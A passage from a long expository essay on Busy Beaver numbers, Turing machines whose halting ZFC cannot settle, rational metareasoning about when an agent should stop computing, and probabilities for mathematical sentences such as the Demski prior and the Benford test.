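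4. If n is at least c, then n + c is at most 2n. Adding states never lowers BB, so BB(2n) and BB(2n + 1) are both greater than f(2n + 1), which is at least as large as f(2n).

Every number from 2c onward has the form 2n or 2n + 1 with n at least c, so BB is greater than f from there on. No program can compute BB(n), or even an upper bound on it, for every n, because BB eventually exceeds any function a program can compute.

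For a single n, the claim "BB(n) = b" has two parts. "BB(n) is at least b" is Σ1, and one n-state machine that halts after b or more steps confirms it. "BB(n) is at most b" is Π1, and means that every n-state machine still running after b steps will run forever. An agent can run all the n-state machines in parallel and record the longest completed run. That record eventually reaches BB(n), but the agent can't tell from this procedure alone when it has.

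### How BB(5) was proved

Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock established the lower bound in 1989, when they found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. Pascal Michel later worked out what it does, which BusyBeaverWiki's *Collatz like* describes. From time to time the tape holds a single block of n 1s, with the machine just to the left of it. What happens next depends on the remainder when n is divided by 3:

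- If n = 3k, the block grows to 5k + 6.
- If n = 3k + 1, it grows to 5k + 9.
- If n = 3k + 2, the machine soon halts.

Starting from an empty tape, the block lengths are 0, 6, 16, 34, 64, 114, 196, 334, 564, 946, 1,584, 2,646, 4,416, 7,366 and 12,284. The last of these leaves a remainder of 2, so the machine halts. The change from 7,366 to 12,284 alone takes 30,196,527 steps. The rules don't obviously guarantee that a remainder of 2 will ever appear, but anyone with a computer can run the machine and see it halt.

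The upper bound was not established until 2024 because it required a proof about every other five-state machine. Blanchard and colleagues first reduced the 16.7 trillion machines to 181,385,789. Their program starts with an empty table and fills in an entry only when the running machine reaches it. Machines that differ only in entries they never reach, or in the names of their states, then count as one.

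They then ran these machines through a series of "deciders", programs that each recognize certain kinds of halting or non-halting behavior. Most of the deciders look for a set of configurations, meaning combinations of tape, position and state, that includes the starting configuration, contains no halting ones, and that the machine can never leave. A machine with such a set runs forever. For example, if a machine writes a 1 and moves right whenever it reads a 0, the set can be all configurations with only 0s at the machine's position and to its right.

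No decider can work for every machine, and 13 machines needed individual proofs. One of them, Skelet #1, behaves chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps before it enters a repeating loop, so direct simulation would not have reached the loop. *Skelet #17 and the fifth Busy Beaver number* (Xu, 2024) proves that another, Skelet #17, never halts, and the Coq version of the proof is almost 7,000 lines long.

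Coq checked the whole BB(5) argument, whereas Allen Brady's 1983 proof of BB(4) relied partly on his own inspection of long printouts. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, accepted the BB(5) paper for 2026. Lean, a second proof checker, has since confirmed the result. According to the July 2026 issue of *TMBR*, BusyBeaverWiki's monthly newsletter, Marcelo Fornet used the AI model Claude to translate the proofs for all but two machines into Lean, and the translation was complete by 25 July.

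### The sixth number

In June 2025 a contributor known as mxdys found a six-state machine that halts after more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.10 steps. The double arrow stands for a tower of powers, so 10↑↑3 is 10^(10^10), and a tower of fractional height has a value between those of the nearest whole heights. Reading the bound from the right, the first tower is a little over eight 10s high, and each of the next two is as high as the value of the one before it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* that only three years earlier the record had risen from about 10^36,534 to a single tower of fifteen 10s.

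No computer could carry out so many steps one at a time. To simulate such machines, a program first proves general rules, like those for the five-state champion, and then uses each rule to skip a vast number of steps. It may also need the remainder when a number too large to write down is divided by 3, which it can compute using number theory. The lower bound is still certified, because the simulation proves that a particular machine halts and takes at least that many steps.

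The upper bound again requires a proof for every other machine. BusyBeaverWiki keeps a dated list of "holdouts", machines that nobody has shown to halt or to run forever. There were 1,458,704 in May 2023 and 1,094 at the end of June 2026. By 30 October 2026 there were 608 if machines are grouped when the answer for one settles the other, or 1,303 if each is counted separately. The September 2026 issue of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* attributes much of that month's progress to AI solvers.

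Some holdouts turn out to halt. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a contributor called prurq found one that halts after 30,505,241,149,212 steps. An agent that simulated it for ten trillion steps and then assumed it would run forever would have been wrong.

### Antihydra

Antihydra is probably the best-known holdout. In effect, it starts with the number 8 and a counter at 0. In each round, it adds 2 to the counter if the number is even or subtracts 1 if it is odd, then increases the number by half, rounding down. It halts if the counter falls below 0.

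The first six numbers are 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and 60. Only 27 is odd, so the counter goes 2, 4, 6, 5, 7, 9. Antihydra would halt only if odd numbers far outnumbered even ones over a long enough run.

The rule resembles the one in the Collatz conjecture, which also treats even and odd numbers differently and is about where repeated steps lead. No known method settles questions of this kind in general. BusyBeaverWiki connects Antihydra to Kurt Mahler's older unsolved problem about the powers of 3/2, because whether each number in the sequence is even or odd depends on how those powers behave.

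There is a simple estimate of the chance that it halts. Suppose each number is equally likely to be even or odd, like the toss of a fair coin. The counter then rises by 2 or falls by 1 with equal probability, for an average gain of 1/2 per round. Let P(n) be the probability that a counter now at n ever reaches −1. After one round the counter is at n + 2 or n − 1, so

P(n) = ½P(n + 2) + ½P(n − 1).

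Trying P(n) = xⁿ gives x³ − 2x + 1 = 0, whose solutions are 1, (√5 − 1)/2 and a negative number below −1. P(−1) must be 1, because the counter is already there, and P(n) must approach 0 for large n. Only one combination of the solutions satisfies both conditions:

P(n) = ((√5 − 1)/2)^(n+1) ≈ 0.618^(n+1).

Antihydra's estimated chance of halting is about 62% at the start, when the counter is at 0. After six rounds the counter is at 9 and the chance is below 1%. Contributors have simulated Antihydra for 2^38 rounds, or about 275 billion. At that point the number has roughly 48 billion digits, the counter is above 2^37, and the estimated chance of halting is below about 2.9 × 10^−28,723,042,565.

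Busy Beaver researchers call such a machine "probviously" non-halting, a blend of "probably" and "obviously". The estimate assumes that the mix of odd and even numbers will continue to look random, although the rule determines every number. An agent might reasonably have a much higher credence that Antihydra halts than the formula gives, to allow for a pattern that nobody has noticed. But only a very large doubt that Antihydra runs forever would change most decisions. For example, an agent choosing between a guaranteed 9 and a bet that pays 10 if Antihydra runs forever should take the bet as long as its credence that Antihydra halts is below 0.1.

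The same kind of reasoning suggests that some other holdouts do halt. BusyBeaverWiki lists several, including Lucy's Moonlight and a family of 16 related machines. Another machine has an estimated 2/5 chance of halting and a 3/5 chance of settling into a pattern that repeats forever. An agent can therefore be almost certain about Antihydra and still have little confidence in any particular value for BB(6), because one of the machines that probably halt could run for longer than the current champion.

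### Machines that search for a contradiction

Larger machines pose a further obstacle, because a large enough machine can search for a contradiction in ZFC. It counts up from 0, decodes each number as a list of sentences, and halts if the list is a valid ZFC proof of "0 = 1". If ZFC is consistent, the machine runs forever, but by Gödel's second theorem ZFC cannot prove this. The machine needs surprisingly few states, because they only have to encode the program, and the tape can hold as much data as the search requires.

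Yedidia (2015), in *A relatively small turing machine whose behavior is independent of set theory*, gave an explicit machine with 340,943 states whose behavior ZFC cannot settle. A year later, Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, reduced this to 7,910. That machine tests a statement by the logician Harvey Friedman instead of searching through proofs, and relies on a result for which Friedman has not published a proof. Stefan O'Rear returned to the direct search and reached 748 states within the month. The main records since 2016, as listed by BusyBeaverWiki, are these:

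| States | Date | Discoverer |
|---|---|---|
| 7,910 | May 2016 | Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson |
| 748 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear |
| 636 | August 2024 | Rohan Ridenour |
| 432 | August 2025 | Andrew J. Wade |
| 335 | 11 October 2026 | Jeff Ketchersid |
| 254 | 13 October 2026 | Mira, using ChatGPT |
| 230 | 19 October 2026 | Elliot Glazer, using ChatGPT |
| 215 | 21 October 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov |

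The last three have formal proofs in Rocq (formerly Coq), which their discoverers or colleagues wrote with help from AI models. Part of the reduction in states came from replacing ZFC with simpler theories that are inconsistent if and only if ZFC is. The axiom of choice can be dropped, for example, because adding it to the other axioms never introduces a contradiction. The theory behind the 230-state machine appears to need only one axiom pattern, as theHigherGeometer (2026) noted on Mathstodon.

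In February 2026 Matthew House built a 372-state machine that does the same for PA by searching for a contradiction in a simple theory at least as strong as PA. The October machines are smaller and also work for PA. ZFC proves that PA is consistent, so if PA could prove that ZFC is consistent, it could also prove its own consistency. In November, according to theHigherGeometer (2026), a contributor used GPT-6 Astra to find a 192-state machine that halts if and only if New Foundations, an alternative set theory, is inconsistent. New Foundations is stronger than PA, so PA cannot prove that this machine runs forever. The machine did not set a new record for ZFC, because New Foundations is weaker than ZFC.

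### Why ZFC cannot prove the value of BB(215)

Assume that ZFC is consistent, and suppose that it proved "BB(215) is at most b" for some particular number b, however large.

1. ZFC can reproduce any finite calculation, so it proves that the 215-state machine has not halted after b steps.
2. If BB(215) is at most b, a 215-state machine that has not halted after b steps never will.
3. ZFC would therefore prove that the machine runs forever, and so that ZFC is consistent, which is impossible.

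So ZFC cannot prove any upper bound on BB(215), let alone its exact value. The same is true for every larger number of states, because an upper bound on a later Busy Beaver number is also an upper bound on BB(215). Oscar Cunningham observed that, conversely, even PA could prove that ZFC is consistent if the true value of BB(215) were added as an axiom.

Nobody knows where between 6 and 215 states the Busy Beaver values become unprovable in ZFC. The range starts at 6 because the proof of BB(5) uses only methods that work within ZFC. Aaronson conjectured that ZFC cannot prove the value of BB(20), and that PA cannot prove the value of BB(10). Some values in this range also depend on open problems. A 15-state machine encodes a number-theoretic conjecture by Paul Erdős, and a 25-state machine halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. A proof of the value of BB(25) would therefore also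 settle Goldbach's conjecture.

With a suitable large cardinal axiom added to ZFC, an agent can prove that ZFC is consistent and that the 215-state machine runs forever. To find BB(215), it would also have to determine whether every other 215-state machine halts. House has built a 493-state machine whose behavior is independent even of ZFC with one such axiom added.

### Choosing a goal that the agent can meet

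Suppose a designer gives an agent a reward of 10 for stating BB(n) correctly. For n = 5, the agent can find the number by running machines and cite the Coq proof that no other machine exceeds it. For n = 6, the agent can only assign probabilities to candidates, and the designer cannot tell whether the reward is due. For n = 215, a designer who insists on a proof from ZFC will never give the reward if ZFC is consistent.

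The designer could instead reward the agent for proving lower bounds, with larger rewards for larger bounds. The agent can then get some reward for any n, because it can always prove a lower bound by showing that some n-state machine halts. ZFC proves every true lower bound, including the one equal to BB(215) itself. An agent might therefore find the longest-running 215-state machine that halts and prove exactly how long it runs, but it could not prove from ZFC that no other halting 215-state machine runs longer.

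## When to stop computing and act, 1968 onwards

An agent working on an open question can usually keep computing, for example by running a Busy Beaver machine for another trillion steps or searching through longer proofs. But computing uses time and electricity, and the agent may have a decision to make. In the 1960s researchers began to treat computing as an action that uses resources and is worth taking only if the agent expects it to lead to a better decision.

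According to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012), J. E. Matheson and I. J. Good independently proposed this in 1968. Good wanted to control the search of a chess program. In 1971 he introduced the term "Type II rationality" for "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". Type I rationality ignores those costs.

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) questions whether Good's definition can be made precise in a useful way. Taken literally, the definition compares what the agent did with every other combination of deliberation and action open to it. A chess program would have to examine exactly those positions that lead it to the best move in time, although it can't know beforehand which they are. The paper's alternative is bounded optimality, the property of a program that does best on a given machine in a given environment. Such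 a program may sometimes waste effort, as long as no other program for that machine does better overall.

### When delay is costly

Horvitz's 1987 paper *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* applied the idea to urgent medical decisions. A patient in intensive care develops breathing problems, and a computer must estimate the probability of some condition before deciding on a costly treatment. Running the computer longer makes the estimate more precise but keeps the patient waiting. Horvitz multiplies the value of the answer by a discount factor that falls from 1 toward 0 over time. The computer should stop when the product is largest.

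Suppose the answer is worth 60 after one minute, 80 after two, 90 after three and 95 after four. If each minute of delay removes 10% of the remaining value, the values become about 54, 65, 66 and 62, so the computer should stop after three minutes. If the patient's oxygen drops and each minute removes 30%, they become about 42, 39, 31 and 23, so it should stop after one.

Urgency can also change which method is best. Horvitz illustrates this with hypothetical curves for two methods, a slow one that ends up more precise and a cruder one that improves faster at the start. The cruder one is better when time is short.

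### The value of a computation

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned this into a rule for choosing individual steps of reasoning, which they set out in their 1991 book *Do the Right Thing*. Let α be the action that looks best now and α_S the one that looks best after a computation S. In the version that Liu (1999) summarizes in *Rational Metareasoning*, the expected value of S is

V(S) = E[Û_S(α_S) − Û_S(α)] − TC(|S|).

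Here Û_S is the agent's estimate of an action's utility after S, E averages over the possible results of S, and TC(|S|) is the utility lost to the time S takes. The first term is never negative, because the agent keeps α unless another action looks better. It is zero if no result of S would change the agent's choice. The agent keeps performing the computation with the highest value until none has a positive value, then takes the action that looks best.

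Calculating V exactly is usually impractical, since the value of one step can depend on everything the agent might compute afterward. Russell and Wefald therefore made several simplifying assumptions:

- The cost of a computation depends only on how long it takes, and is the same whichever action the agent finally chooses.
- The agent compares single steps, not long sequences of them.
- It values each step as if it would act immediately afterward.
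- Each step affects only a known part of the agent's estimates, such as the value of one chess move.

Suppose the two levers now pay ten times as much as before, so that lever A pays 100 if some sentence is true and 0 otherwise, and lever B pays 40 either way. At a credence of 0.5, lever A is worth 50 and is the better choice for now. A computation costs 5 and has a 0.3 chance of settling the sentence. Otherwise it leaves the credence at 0.5. An agent that knew the answer would get 100 if the sentence were true and 40 if it were false, or 70 on average. The value of the computation is therefore

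V = 0.3 × (70 − 50) − 5 = 1,

and the agent should compute. If this fails and another round has only a 0.2 chance of settling the sentence, that round has a value of 0.2 × 20 − 5 = −1, so the agent should pull lever A. The break-even chance is 0.25.

The agent gains only from finding out that the sentence is false, because otherwise it would pull lever A regardless. It has a 0.15 chance of finding this out and would then gain 40, so the expected gain before the cost is again 6. A round that could find only proofs, with a 0.3 chance of finding one if the sentence is true, would be worth nothing to this agent. A proof would confirm its choice, and failing to find one would lower its credence only to about 0.41, still just high enough to prefer lever A. At a credence of 0.9, even a guaranteed answer would gain only 0.1 × 40 = 4, less than the cost of one round.

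Russell tested the approach on the board game Othello in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (1990). His program estimated whether examining one more position was likely to change its choice of move. Its opponent used alpha-beta search, a standard method, to look six moves ahead, and both programs evaluated positions in the same way. Russell's program won six of the eight games and examined 76,371 positions, while its opponent examined 4,640,323, about 61 times as many. Eight games are too few to show much about playing strength.

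### Looking only one step ahead

Valuing each step as if it were the last can make an agent stop too early. Suppose a calculation takes two rounds, each of which lowers the payoff by 5, and reveals nothing until the end, when it settles the sentence. The first round alone has a value of −5, so an agent that looks one step ahead pulls lever A at once, even though the two rounds together have a value of 20 − 10 = 10. Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), called the single-step assumption untenable in general, although their Othello program did well with it.

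Hay and colleagues proved that whenever the one-step rule calls for another computation, the best policy is also to continue, so the rule can err only by stopping too early. They also proved that stopping is right if the rule would stop now and in every situation that further computation could lead to. In the earlier example, the agent was therefore right to stop at a 0.2 chance if no later round would have a chance above 0.25. If a third round had a 0.5 chance, going through the second to reach it would be worthwhile, since the two have a combined value of −1 + 0.8 × 5 = 3.

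They also prove that the expected number of computations under the best policy is at most the value of knowing the answer divided by the cost of one computation. For the levers, this bound is 20/5 = 4 rounds. If every round has a 0.3 chance of success, the agent should continue until it learns the answer, which takes about 3.3 rounds on average.

An unlucky agent may take much longer. After ten failures it has spent 50, more than the 40 it could gain by switching levers, but the next round still has a value of 1. The earlier costs are gone whether it continues or not. Hay and colleagues give an example in which the best policy stops with probability 1 but has no upper limit on how many computations it may run first.

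To avoid stopping too early, they proposed a "blinkered" rule, which considers any number of computations about one action but ignores computations about the others. They tested it on simulated choices among 25 actions with unknown success rates. Its average loss, including a penalty for computing, was lower than that of the one-step rule and the other methods they tried.

For Go, they used a related rule based on upper limits on the benefit of further simulations. On a 9×9 board, with 10,000 simulations per move and a suitable stopping threshold, it won 64% of games against UCT, a standard way of choosing which moves to simulate. The rule saved simulations on easy moves for use on later ones, which helped most when the simulation budget was neither very small nor very large.

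### When to give up on a proof

A search for a proof or refutation of an independent sentence runs forever unless the agent stops it. Hay and colleagues proved that an agent following the best policy will stop computing with probability 1 if the possible payoffs from acting are bounded and each computation subtracts a fixed positive amount from the payoff. The theorem does not cover an agent that subtracts nothing for computing, such as an imagined AI that uses up the world's resources on a conjecture.

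A failed search may also be only weak evidence about whether the sentence is true. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.5 in a conjecture and thinks a month's search has a 1% chance of finding a proof if the conjecture is true. A month without success lowers its credence only to about 0.497. The failure may be stronger evidence about whether the agent's method can settle the question at all.

For example, suppose the agent with the two levers thinks there is a 0.75 chance that its method can settle the sentence. If it can, each hour of computing has a 1/2 chance of success. Proofs and refutations are equally likely, so failure does not change the agent's credence in the sentence. Each hour reduces the agent's payoff by 5.

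| Failed hours | Credence that the method can work | Chance of success in the next hour | Value of the next hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.21 | −0.7 |

The agent should give up after only two hours without success, because it expects any proof or refutation to turn up quickly.

The calculation is different if the proof might be long. Suppose a program tries every text in order of length, using an alphabet of ten symbols and checking a billion texts per second. It needs 100 seconds for all texts of 11 symbols, and ten times as long for each additional symbol. Suppose the agent also thinks each length has a 5% chance of containing a proof or refutation when the search reaches it. Searching one more length then has an expected gain of 0.05 × 20 = 1. If each hour of searching subtracts 5 from the gain, searching the texts of 11 symbols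 subtracts about 0.14 and searching those of 12 subtracts about 1.39, so the agent should stop after 11.

If the stakes were ten times higher, the agent should search for about ten times as long, but this would extend the longest proofs it could check by only one symbol. The chance of success per hour falls slowly. An agent that had already searched for a year would have about the same chance of success in the next nine years as it had in the last eleven months. There would be no clear point at which the agent could conclude from its failure that the search was hopeless.

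Real theorem provers do not try every text, and interesting proofs are much longer than 11 symbols. A better search method changes how quickly the work grows with the length of the proof. The agent still has to estimate how likely further search is to succeed. Two agents with the same credence in a conjecture can reasonably stop at very different times if they disagree about how long its proof is likely to be.

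### Deciding how long to decide

Estimating the value of a computation also takes time. Russell acknowledged that his formula was hard to evaluate during a game, and his program relied on precomputed tables and approximations. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* shows that choosing what to compute can be intractable. An agent could first consider whether the estimate is worth making, but that would also take time.

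Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, describes this regress for someone deciding how much to save for retirement. The person must choose an amount, a method for choosing the amount, and a method for choosing that method. Lin observes in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* (2014) that people do stop somewhere in daily life. The difficulty is to explain what makes it rational to stop.

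Horvitz thought experience or rules of thumb would have to limit the effort spent on such higher-level reasoning. Jon Elster suggested that at some level a person should stop deliberating and settle for a good enough option. Thorstad replies that acting without further thought does not guarantee a good enough result. The person must also decide what counts as good enough, which raises the same problem.

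Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, took the opposite approach and continued the regress past every finite level to model how the agent perceives all its options, including every way to refine its perceptions. The agent must then choose the option it perceives as best, so Lipman concludes that economists can consistently model limited rationality as an optimal choice. This answers an objection to the economists' model but is less useful to an agent with limited time. Thorstad points out that each level is harder to think about than the last, and that further levels soon offer little benefit.

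Thorstad's own solution is to judge each level separately. Whether an action is rational depends on its expected utility, and whether a way of deliberating is rational depends on its own expected utility, taking into account the time and effort that thinking takes. A person can therefore deliberate rationally and still act irrationally. At some levels the best choice may be not to deliberate at all.

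This seems right to me as an account of what to evaluate, but it does not give the agent a stopping time.

The stakes do set a limit. In the lever example, the next round of computing has a value of 1 or −1, so it isn't worth spending more than 1 to find out which.

A designer can also do most of the higher-level reasoning in advance. *Learning to select computations* (2017) treats reasoning as a decision process in which the states are the agent's beliefs and the actions are computations, each with a penalty. The agent can then learn a policy for choosing computations before it has to use it. In *Principles of Metalevel Control*, Hay trained such policies for the board game Hex. Training started from UCT and produced policies that beat UCT when the number of computations was small. The designer still has to decide how much training is worthwhile, but the same training can serve many decisions.

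### Language models that learn how long to reason

Many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Each token, a word or part of a word, takes computing time. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applied Russell and Wefald's value of computation to the choice of how much to reason. In 2025 several groups trained models to adjust the length of their reasoning, using length penalties or special tokens that track a budget.

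Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, trained a small model with 1.5 billion parameters to begin each response by choosing among three modes: answering as quickly as possible, reasoning briefly or reasoning at length. Averaged over three training runs, response length on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, fell from 4,796 tokens to 2,811, while accuracy fell from 79.6% to 78.2%. Without further training, the model used 76% fewer tokens on the easier GSM8K problems.

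On MATH500, the model uses 1,985 fewer tokens per problem on average, but its accuracy is 1.4 percentage points lower, so it saves about 142,000 tokens for each correct answer lost. Someone who values a correct answer at more than the cost of those tokens is better off with the original model.

*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that the length of reasoning affects accuracy mainly on questions that a model solves in some attempts but not others, so harder questions do not always benefit from more reasoning. The value of computation would predict this, since extra reasoning is wasted if the answer will be right or wrong regardless. The paper's training method compares several responses to each question to estimate whether longer or shorter reasoning helps. It raised accuracy by up to 4% and shortened reasoning by 37%.

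A reasoning budget that is too tight can reduce accuracy. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) trained models with a penalty for reasoning beyond a set length. A budget of 512 tokens roughly halved the length of reasoning, but one measure of accuracy fell to 52.9%, and the released models used a training budget of 3,072 tokens. *Budget Internalization* (2026) describes another trade-off, in which training with a fixed budget improves accuracy within that budget but reduces the benefit of allowing more reasoning later.

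The mathematics problems in these experiments have known answers, so training can show how often extra reasoning succeeds. No such record exists for an unsettled conjecture, and a model's training on solved problems may be a poor guide to how long it should keep trying to settle one.

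## Probabilities for mathematical sentences before logical induction, up to 2015

An agent that stops computing before it has an answer must act on a credence. But the standard rules of probability assume logical omniscience. If A implies B, they require B to be at least as probable as A, so an agent certain of the axioms of arithmetic must be certain of every theorem, however long its proof.

In 1967 Savage returned to the digits of π to show how strange this is. A person who had to bet on a remote digit could comply fully with the theory only by calculating it, even if the calculation cost more than the prize. If the prize is $10 and the calculation costs $1,000, a sensible person guesses. The theory doesn't account for the guess or for the decision not to calculate.

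The usual defense of the rules is that breaking them leads to certain losses. Someone with a credence of 0.1 that the digit is 7 should be willing to sell, for $1, a ticket that pays $10 if it is. If the digit is 7, the seller is certain to lose $9. But only a buyer who knows the digit can exploit this, just as a better-informed buyer can exploit any seller.

### Hacking and Garber

In the same issue of *Philosophy of Science*, Ian Hacking proposed weaker rules. He replaced logical possibility with possibility for a particular person, where a sentence is possible for anyone who does not know it is false. A person can know A, and know that A implies B, without having inferred B. The rules of probability then apply only to implications the person has noticed. Someone who has not noticed that 7 × 13 = 91 may have a credence of 0.8 that 91 is prime, but must drop it to 0 after noticing.

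These rules allow a credence of either 0.1 or 0.9 that a remote digit is 7. They therefore let a bettor be uncertain about the digit but don't determine which odds the bettor should accept.

Daniel Garber used a similar idea in 1983 to explain how a logical discovery can support a scientific theory. Astronomers had known since the 19th century that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the difference, and physicists counted this as strong support. In standard probability theory, an observation that already has a probability of 1 cannot support a theory. Garber answered that the new information was that general relativity implies the observed shift.

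Call the theory T and the observation E. Garber treated "T implies E" as a basic sentence without internal structure, so its credence can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. One rule connects it to its meaning: anyone certain of both T and "T implies E" must be certain of E. Suppose a physicist has a credence of 0.2 in T, and thinks the implication has a probability of 0.6 if T is true and 0.3 if T is false. Learning the implication then raises the credence in T to

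(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 1/3.

Jeffrey's *Bayesianism with a Human Face* added to Garber's treatment in the same volume. Garber's proof that suitable credences exist shows that learning an implication can support a theory, but not that it should, because nothing in the account explains why the physicist starts with 0.6 and 0.3. Garber's reasoner must also know everything that follows from the meanings of "and", "or" and "not". This can always be worked out with a truth table, but the table's length doubles with each additional basic sentence.

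### Why no program computes a coherent assignment

Gaifman had begun a more mathematical approach in 1964 by studying probabilities for all the sentences of a formal language at once. An assignment P of credences to sentences is coherent, relative to axioms such as PA, if it meets three conditions:

- P(A) = 1 if the axioms prove A.
- P(A) = 0 if the axioms refute A.
- P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B) for all sentences A and B.

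*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) notes that coherent probability assignments correspond to probability distributions over complete extensions of the axioms. A complete extension assigns true or false to every sentence without contradicting itself or the axioms. P(A) is the probability that an extension drawn from the corresponding distribution assigns true to A.

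If PA is consistent, no program can compute a coherent assignment for it. Suppose one could, at least to any accuracy requested. Mercier and colleagues show how to extract a complete answer sheet from it:

1. List all sentences. The sheet begins empty.
2. Let C be the combination of all answers so far, with P(C) above 0, and let S be the next sentence. Since P(C) = P(C and S) + P(C and not S), at least one of the two terms is above 0. Compute both more and more accurately until one is visibly above 0, and write down that answer.
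3. Every combination of answers has a credence above 0, so PA refutes none of them. The finished sheet is therefore consistent with PA and answers every question.

A program T could then look up any sentence on the sheet. By Gödel's diagonal lemma, there is a sentence D that PA proves equivalent to "T marks D false". If T marks D true, PA can reproduce that calculation and so refutes D. If T marks D false, PA proves D. The sheet contradicts PA either way, so T cannot exist.

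A program that only kept raising lower bounds toward the credences would not help. Subtracting a lower bound on the credence in "not A" from 1 gives an upper bound on the credence in A, so the program could be used to compute the credence to any accuracy. A program's credences must therefore either violate part of coherence or be reached only in the limit.

### Proposals from 2004 to 2014

In 2004 Gaifman gave up coherence over the whole language. In his account, an agent has credences only in a finite set of sentences, and those credences must be coherent only with respect to deductions whose every step is in the set. For example, Marin Mersenne wrongly believed in the 17th century that 2^67 − 1 is prime. An agent can coherently share this belief if its set does not include "193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287 = 2^67 − 1" or any other way to refute it. Such an agent needs to check only finitely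 many deductions. But its credences depend on which sentences are in the set, and coherence alone still does not determine which of the many coherent assignments it should use.

Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, kept full coherence and asked for more, so that a reasoner could learn general claims from examples. They imposed two further conditions:

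- **Gaifman's condition.** The credence in "every number has the property" is the limit of the credences in "0, 1, …, n all have it" as n grows.
- **Cournot's condition.** A sentence has a credence above 0 if it is true in at least one structure where the language can name enough objects to tell different functions apart.

Suppose the credence in a general claim is 0.1. By the first condition, the credence that the first n numbers all have the property must fall toward 0.1 as n grows. When that credence is 0.2, confirming the n cases raises the credence in the general claim to 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. When it is 0.11, confirming them raises the credence in the general claim to about 0.91. Hutter and colleagues contrast this with an assignment that treats the color of each raven as a separate coin toss. After a million black ravens, that assignment still gives probability 1/2 to the next raven being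 black, and it gives probability 1 to the existence of a raven of another color.

They proved that assignments with both properties exist but did not show how to compute one. They call their example of an agent that uses such an assignment "fictitious" and leave approximating it as an open problem.

Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) defines credences by a random process. Starting from some axioms, the process draws sentences one at a time forever, with shorter ones more likely, and discards any that contradict those it has kept. The credence in a sentence is the chance that the process eventually keeps it. If each draw had a 2% chance of being A and a 1% chance of being "not A", and no other sentence affected which of the two was kept, the credence in A would be 2/3.

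This assignment is coherent. A theorem never contradicts a consistent set that includes the axioms, so the process eventually keeps it with probability 1. The process never keeps a refutable sentence. For every other sentence, it eventually keeps either the sentence or its negation.

No program can run the process exactly, because no program can always tell whether a set of sentences is consistent. Demski's approximation searches for a contradiction for a fixed time after each draw, and removes the last sentence if it finds one. It stops when it has kept either A or "not A", records which, and starts again with a longer time limit. The fraction of runs that end with A converges to the credence in A. The approximation treats a theorem like an unprovable sentence until the time limit is long enough to find a proof.

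Demski's prior is therefore limit-computable, but it cannot learn general claims as thoroughly as the prior of Hutter and colleagues. Demski acknowledges that its credence in a general claim need not approach 1 as instances accumulate. A random theory can contain every instance of the claim and also the sentence "there is a counterexample", because first-order axioms allow numbers that counting up from zero never reaches.

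*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty A Modification to the Demski Prior* describes a version of the Demski prior that draws random programs and adds the sentences they print, which resembles Solomonoff induction. But *A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* sketches an argument that this version lacks Solomonoff induction's good properties on empirical questions.

*New report* (2014), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes Paul Christiano's proposal for a tractable algorithm that assigns probabilities to sentences and updates them on observations. Christiano relaxed the requirement of logical consistency to suit a reasoner with limited resources, while trying to keep useful inferences. Such an algorithm can't assign probability 1 to every theorem, so its probabilities may violate implications it has not yet processed.

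### The Benford test

MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* treats respecting implications and recognizing frequencies as separate parts of the task. If 90% of similar claims have turned out true and the agent has no time to examine this one, 0.9 is a sensible credence, but the hard part is deciding which claims are similar.

Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a test of this second ability. It uses the numbers 3↑3, 3↑↑3, 3↑↑↑3 and so on, where each additional arrow repeats the previous operation. The first is 27 and the second is 3^27, or 7,625,597,484,987. The third is an exponential tower of that many 3s, and probably nobody will ever know its first digit.

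All these numbers are powers of 3, and about 30.1% of powers of 3 begin with a 1. The first digit of 3^k is 1 when the fractional part of k × log₁₀(3) is below log₁₀(2) ≈ 0.30103, and these fractional parts are spread evenly between 0 and 1. This is a case of Benford's law, which describes the first digits of many naturally occurring numbers.

An algorithm passes the Benford test if it runs within a set time limit and its credence in "the first digit of 3↑…↑3, with n arrows, is 1" approaches 0.30103 as n grows. For an agent with this credence, a ticket that pays 10 if the first digit is 1 is worth about 3, so the agent should prefer it to a guaranteed 2.

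A programmer could pass the test by writing 0.30103 into the program. The general version prevents this by covering every family of sentences that behaves like tosses of a biased coin. The family must be infinite and quick to recognize, and each of its sentences must have a proof or a refutation. No quick program may pick out members that are true noticeably more or less often than the coin's probability p. If a program of k bits picks out at least m members, the frequency of truths among the first m must differ from p by less than

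c × k × √(log log m) / √m,

where c is the same for every program and every m. A real coin would satisfy this with probability 1 for some c. Garrabrant and colleagues assume that the sentences about first digits do too.

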